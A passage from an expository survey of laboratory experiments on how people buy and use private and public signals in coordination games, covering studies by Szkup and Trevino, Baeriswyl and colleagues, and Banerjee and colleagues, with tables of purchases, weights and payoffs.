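As the number of signals grows, the planner's threshold approaches zero, because almost every depositor eventually has enough good news to stay. This planner has a narrower aim than the one in earlier sections, and ignores both the cost of the signals and the losses of depositors whom misleading good news persuades to stay with a failing bank.

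The planner's policy is also hard to carry out, because it requires knowing what each depositor believes. Liao and Szkup show that a government cannot move the threshold by refunding part of the cost of investigating, even if the refund depends on whether the depositor then stays or withdraws. To move the threshold, the government would have to change the payoffs from staying. In the example, insurance that cut a depositor's loss in a failed bank from 1 to 0.25 would lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2, regardless of the cost of information.

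## Laboratory tests

Outside the laboratory, economists can usually see what people did, but not what they knew at the time or how much money or effort they put into learning it. For example, a firm's price is on record, but usually not which reports its managers read before setting it or how carefully they read them. Szkup and Trevino, in *Information acquisition and self-selection in coordination games*, say this gap is why there is so little empirical work on costly learning in such games, and Banerjee, Qu and Zhao (2018), in *Clarity Trumps Content*, make the same point about stock-market data. In an experiment, the researcher chooses the state, generates the signals and records every purchase, so most of the direct evidence comes from students who earn about $25 each for playing the game on computers.

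### When everyone receives free signals

Mistakes in using signals change how much the signals are worth, so it helps to begin with free signals. The usual baseline is a 2014 experiment by Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann, *Measuring agents' reaction to private and public information in games with strategic complementarities*. According to the summary in Szkup and Trevino's *Biases in Information Choice and its Use* (2025), subjects respond to the coordination weight r in the predicted direction but put less weight on public information than they would in equilibrium.

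Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand repeated that game in *Double overreaction in beauty-contests with information acquisition* (2019) with 72 people in Strasbourg, mostly students, in groups of six. Each subject saw a public and a private signal of equal precision, and r was 0.85. A pure forecaster would give the public signal a weight of 0.5, and the equilibrium weight is 0.87. The average subject gave it 0.68. The maximum payoff was 50 points a round, and if everyone used the average weight, the expected loss would be about 3.5 points, compared with 2.6 in equilibrium.

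The subjects also forecast what the others would do, and they gave the public signal too little weight. Their forecasts gave it a weight of 0.69, but a correct forecast would have given it 0.84. The others put a weight of 0.68 on the public signal and 0.32 on private signals that the subject could not see. The best guess of those private signals lies halfway between the public signal and the subject's own, which adds 0.16 to the weight on the public signal. Subjects seem to have skipped this step and made their forecasts as if everyone else had seen the same private signal as they had.

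Experimenters often describe such behaviour by counting steps of reasoning. A level-0 player ignores the others and chooses the best estimate of the state, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level-0 players, and so on. Here the weights on the public signal are 0.50 at level 0, 0.71 at level 1 and 0.80 at level 2, approaching 0.87 as the levels rise. Baeriswyl and colleagues find that most choices correspond to levels between 0 and 2. This could matter for policy, because Banerjee and colleagues report that Cornand and Heinemann later showed that better public information no longer does harm in Morris and Shin's game if people reason only a few steps ahead.

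### Buying precision, alone and with a partner

Szkup and Trevino let people buy their private signals. They ran 12 treatments with 466 students at two universities, and compared a two-player game with the same task done alone. In the main treatments, the state had a standard deviation of 18, and everyone saw a public signal whose error had a standard deviation of only 1. Each subject then chose a private signal from a menu. The last column gives the expected loss of someone who works alone and uses both signals correctly.

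| Standard deviation of the private signal's error | Price in points | Expected loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.99 |

The public signal is so precise that even perfect knowledge of the state would reduce the expected loss by only about one point. The cheapest signal is therefore the best choice, both for someone working alone and in the game, where r is 0.25. Subjects also chose it most often in both treatments over the last 30 of the 40 rounds. But many bought the 6-point signal, paying 5 points more to reduce their expected loss by about 0.2.

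| Median payoff in points | Alone | With a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects who bought the cheapest signal | 110.1 | 110.2 |
| Subjects who bought the 6-point signal | 105.3 | 105.1 |
| Equilibrium play | 110.4 | 110.8 |

In these treatments subjects could only err by buying too much, because the cheapest signal was also the least precise. Szkup and Trevino therefore ran other treatments in which the public signal's error had a standard deviation of 15. The 6-point signal was then the best choice, and it was again the most common. Better public information thus crowded out private learning, as the theory predicts.

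Most of the subjects who departed from equilibrium again bought too much precision. For someone working alone, buying too little was the worse mistake. The 12-point signal was about 2 points worse than the best choice, while the 2.5-point signal was about 21 points worse. Some of the excess buying may therefore have been caution.

Subjects who started with expensive signals also rarely tried the cheapest one. In the first ten rounds of the game, those who had just bought the 6-point signal switched to the cheapest only 7% of the time, so they had little chance to learn that it would have worked almost as well.

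### Why subjects overuse private signals in the game

Having a partner had little effect on which signals subjects eventually bought, but a large effect on how they used them. Subjects who worked alone weighted their signals roughly as a Bayesian forecaster would. In the game, subjects who had bought the 6-point signal and expected their partner to hold the cheapest one gave public information a weight of about 0.60, below the equilibrium weight of 0.85.

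This error reduced their payoffs by only about 0.3 points a round, compared with the 5 points they overspent on the signal. The extra loss is the square of the error in the weight (0.25²) times the mean squared gap between the two kinds of information (5). Before subtracting the cost of signals, the median payoff was 99.1 for these buyers and 99.2 for those who bought the cheapest signal.

People may overuse a signal because they have paid for it. To test this sunk-cost explanation, Szkup and Trevino gave some subjects signals of fixed precision for free. Overuse persisted. Among subjects with the better signal, those who received it for free overused it less than buyers did when r was 0.25, but not when r was 0.75. The difference at 0.25 may not reflect sunk costs, because the free signals also went to people who would not have bought them and who may be better at using information.

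Subjects might also doubt that their partner will play sensibly. In another treatment, they played against a computer that they knew would choose and use information optimally, but they didn't know its strategy. Those who bought too much precision still overused it.

Subjects improved most when Szkup and Trevino showed each of them the best statistical guess of their partner's private signal. With this hint, those who had bought the cheapest signal used their information as in equilibrium. Those with better signals still overused them, but much less, and fewer subjects bought too much precision. This fits the forecasts in Strasbourg, where subjects also seemed to have trouble working out what others had seen.

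The two experiments differ, however, on whether limited reasoning can explain the results. In Strasbourg, the average weight lay between level 0 and equilibrium, as expected if people stop reasoning early. In Szkup and Trevino's game, a level-0 player, who ignores the partner, would give public information a weight of 0.80 with the 6-point signal, so a weight of 0.60 is even further from equilibrium. Szkup and Trevino conclude that limited reasoning is unlikely to explain their results, and they reject overconfidence and several other standard explanations on similar grounds.

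Overuse makes excess buying less of a mistake, because relying too heavily on a private signal does more harm when the signal is poor. Szkup and Trevino calculate that the loss from buying the 6-point signal instead of the cheapest is 42.5% smaller for subjects who misuse signals in this way. It is still a loss, so overuse alone cannot explain why they bought it.

### Attention to a source with a shared error

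In the other parts of their experiment, Baeriswyl and colleagues had all 144 subjects divide one unit of attention between two sources. The shared source has source noise with variance 2, and attention reduces the variance of its reading noise from 1 to 0. The private source has no source noise, but the variance of its reading noise rises from 1 to 2 as attention moves to the shared source. Subjects should give all their attention to the private source if they want only to match the state, and all of it to the shared source at r = 0.85.

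| | r = 0, predicted | r = 0, observed | r = 0.85, predicted | r = 0.85, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the shared source | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Weight on the shared source | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

Attention and weight both move in the predicted direction, but by less than predicted. The weight rises by 0.27, 44% of the predicted 0.62. Baeriswyl and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to how subjects divided their attention and the rest to how they used what they had read.

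The other equilibrium at r = 0.85, in which everyone ignores the shared source, cannot explain the low attention. Ignoring the source is worthwhile only if the others give it less than 2.25% of their attention on average, and no group's average fell below 45% in any round. Habit seems to have contributed. Subjects who played the r = 0.85 game after the version without coordination gave the shared source 73% of their attention, while those who played the r = 0.85 game first gave it 82%.

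If everyone behaved like the average subject, the expected loss would be about 4.5 points instead of 2.6 at r = 0.85, and about 8.9 instead of 7.5 at r = 0.

### Clear sources against accurate ones

Myatt and Wallace predict that people who want to coordinate will neglect an accurate source if it is hard to read. Banerjee and colleagues tested this with 144 students, playing in pairs that changed every round. Each subject could use a clear source (source noise with a standard deviation of 30, reading noise of 5) or an accurate one (source noise of 5, reading noise of 30). Someone who cared only about the state would find the two sources equally useful.

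For the first ten rounds, both signals were free. The equilibrium weight on the clear source is 0.55 at r = 0.2 and 0.80 at r = 0.8. In the last five of these rounds, subjects' average weights were 0.47 and 0.61. They therefore gave too much weight to the accurate but unclear source, especially at r = 0.8, where coordination mattered more.

In the next 20 rounds, participants had to pay either 5 or 200 points for each signal they wanted. The table shows what they bought in the last ten of those rounds.

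| r | Price per signal | Equilibrium purchase | Both | Clear only | Accurate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | Both | 86% | 4% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 200 | Both | 64% | 23% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 5 | Both | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 0.8 | 200 | Clear only | 11% | 77% | 12% |

Surprisingly, half of the subjects in the third row did not buy the accurate signal, even though it costs 5 points and should be worth 32 to a player whose partner holds both signals.

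Banerjee and colleagues attribute this neglect to how subjects use the accurate but unclear signal once they have it. If two partners hold both signals and weight them as in equilibrium, each loses 200 points on average before paying for information. With the weights subjects used, about 0.61 and 0.39, each loses 331, because their private misreadings of the accurate signal drive their actions apart. If both held only the clear signal and used it correctly, each would lose 219. Pairs who would overuse the accurate signal are therefore better off without it. A later version of the paper, *Clarity trumps content* by Banerjee, Qu and Zhao, reports that buying too little of the unclear information substantially offsets its overuse.

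With the weights that subjects used, the game has two equilibria at r = 0.8 and a price of 5. Either both partners buy both signals, or both buy only the clear one. The six groups in this treatment did differ in what they bought. Subjects in one group bought both signals 83% of the time, and subjects in another did so only 5% of the time.

The experiment also bears on Hellwig and Veldkamp's prediction that learning is more attractive when others learn. Subjects were more likely to buy the accurate signal when their partner did. But this comparison pools all four treatments, and partners always faced the same r and price, so their purchases would have been somewhat correlated even if neither cared what the other knew. A comparison within treatments is more convincing. At r = 0.8 and a price of 5, subjects were more likely to buy the accurate signal if their partner in the previous round had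 bought it. There was no clear effect in the other three treatments.

### People who buy better signals may be different people

Szkup and Trevino found that people who bought too much precision in the quadratic games ended up poorer. But in their experiment on regime change, the people who bought the most precise signals did better than in equilibrium. In that experiment, 104 students decided whether to invest in a risky project, each with the same partner for 50 rounds. Investing cost 18. It paid θ if θ was at least 100, or if θ was between 0 and 100 and the partner also invested. Before deciding, each student bought a signal whose error had a standard deviation between 1 and 20. The price ranged from 6 for the most precise signal to 1 for the least precise.

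In equilibrium, each partner buys a signal with a standard deviation of 10, which costs 2, and invests if the signal is above 28.3. In the last 25 rounds, 35% of the signals subjects bought had this precision, 42% were more precise and 23% were less precise. The table shows the threshold above which subjects invested, for pairs who settled on similar precision. It covers the 60 subjects who chose their actions after seeing their signals. The other 44 had to state a threshold in advance.

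| Precision that both partners bought | Equilibrium threshold | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|
| High (standard deviation of 1 or 3) | 34 to 35 | 18 |
| Medium (6 or 10) | 28 to 32 | 26 |
| Low (16 or 20) | 19 to 23 | 58 |

Better-informed players were less cautious, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Pairs with precise signals nearly always invested when joint investment was profitable (θ above 18). When θ was between 0 and 100, both partners invested 74% of the time in high-precision pairs and 15% in low-precision pairs. The high-precision subjects earned more than they would have in equilibrium, even after paying for their signals, while the low-precision subjects earned much less.

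In an earlier experiment, Szkup and Trevino assigned precision to subjects instead of letting them choose it. The most precise signals also led to unusually low thresholds, but the differences were smaller. They infer that people inclined to take the risk of investing buy precise signals, while those who intend to play safe save their money. A person's purchase would then be evidence of how they play, as well as affecting what they know.

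This inference rests on small numbers, since only seven pairs settled on high precision and five on low across both versions of the experiment. If it is right, though, it also complicates the comparison between buyers of good and poor signals in the quadratic game, because the signal may not cause the difference in behaviour.

### Half-sized responses and small stakes

In the quadratic experiments, subjects with a stronger wish to coordinate shifted their attention and weights towards shared information, as predicted, but only about half as far. The response in Strasbourg was 44% of the predicted size, similar to the 56% that Banerjee and colleagues found for the weight on the clear source when both signals were free. Purchases of the accurate source were an exception. At a price of 5, the share of subjects who bought it should not have changed when r rose from 0.2 to 0.8, but it fell from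 95% to 51%.

These departures from equilibrium cost subjects little. Szkup and Trevino paid for one round in 40, and each point raised the chance of winning $20 instead of $5 by less than half a percentage point. Buying the 6-point signal instead of the cheapest therefore cost about 32 cents in expected winnings, and overusing it cost about 2 cents. In Strasbourg, a subject who switched from average behaviour at r = 0.85 to the best reply would have gained about 16 euro cents in a round that counted for payment. For Banerjee and colleagues' subjects, the accurate signal was worth about 5 cents net of its price of 5, at the exchange rate in the instructions.

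Subjects had no strong reason to correct these mistakes because the stakes were small, and luck affected each round so much that the mistakes were hard to notice. Trading firms and people who regularly follow a central bank have more money at risk and more experience, and they can hire someone to work out what others are likely to know. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which calculations people find difficult than of how large these errors would be among professionals.
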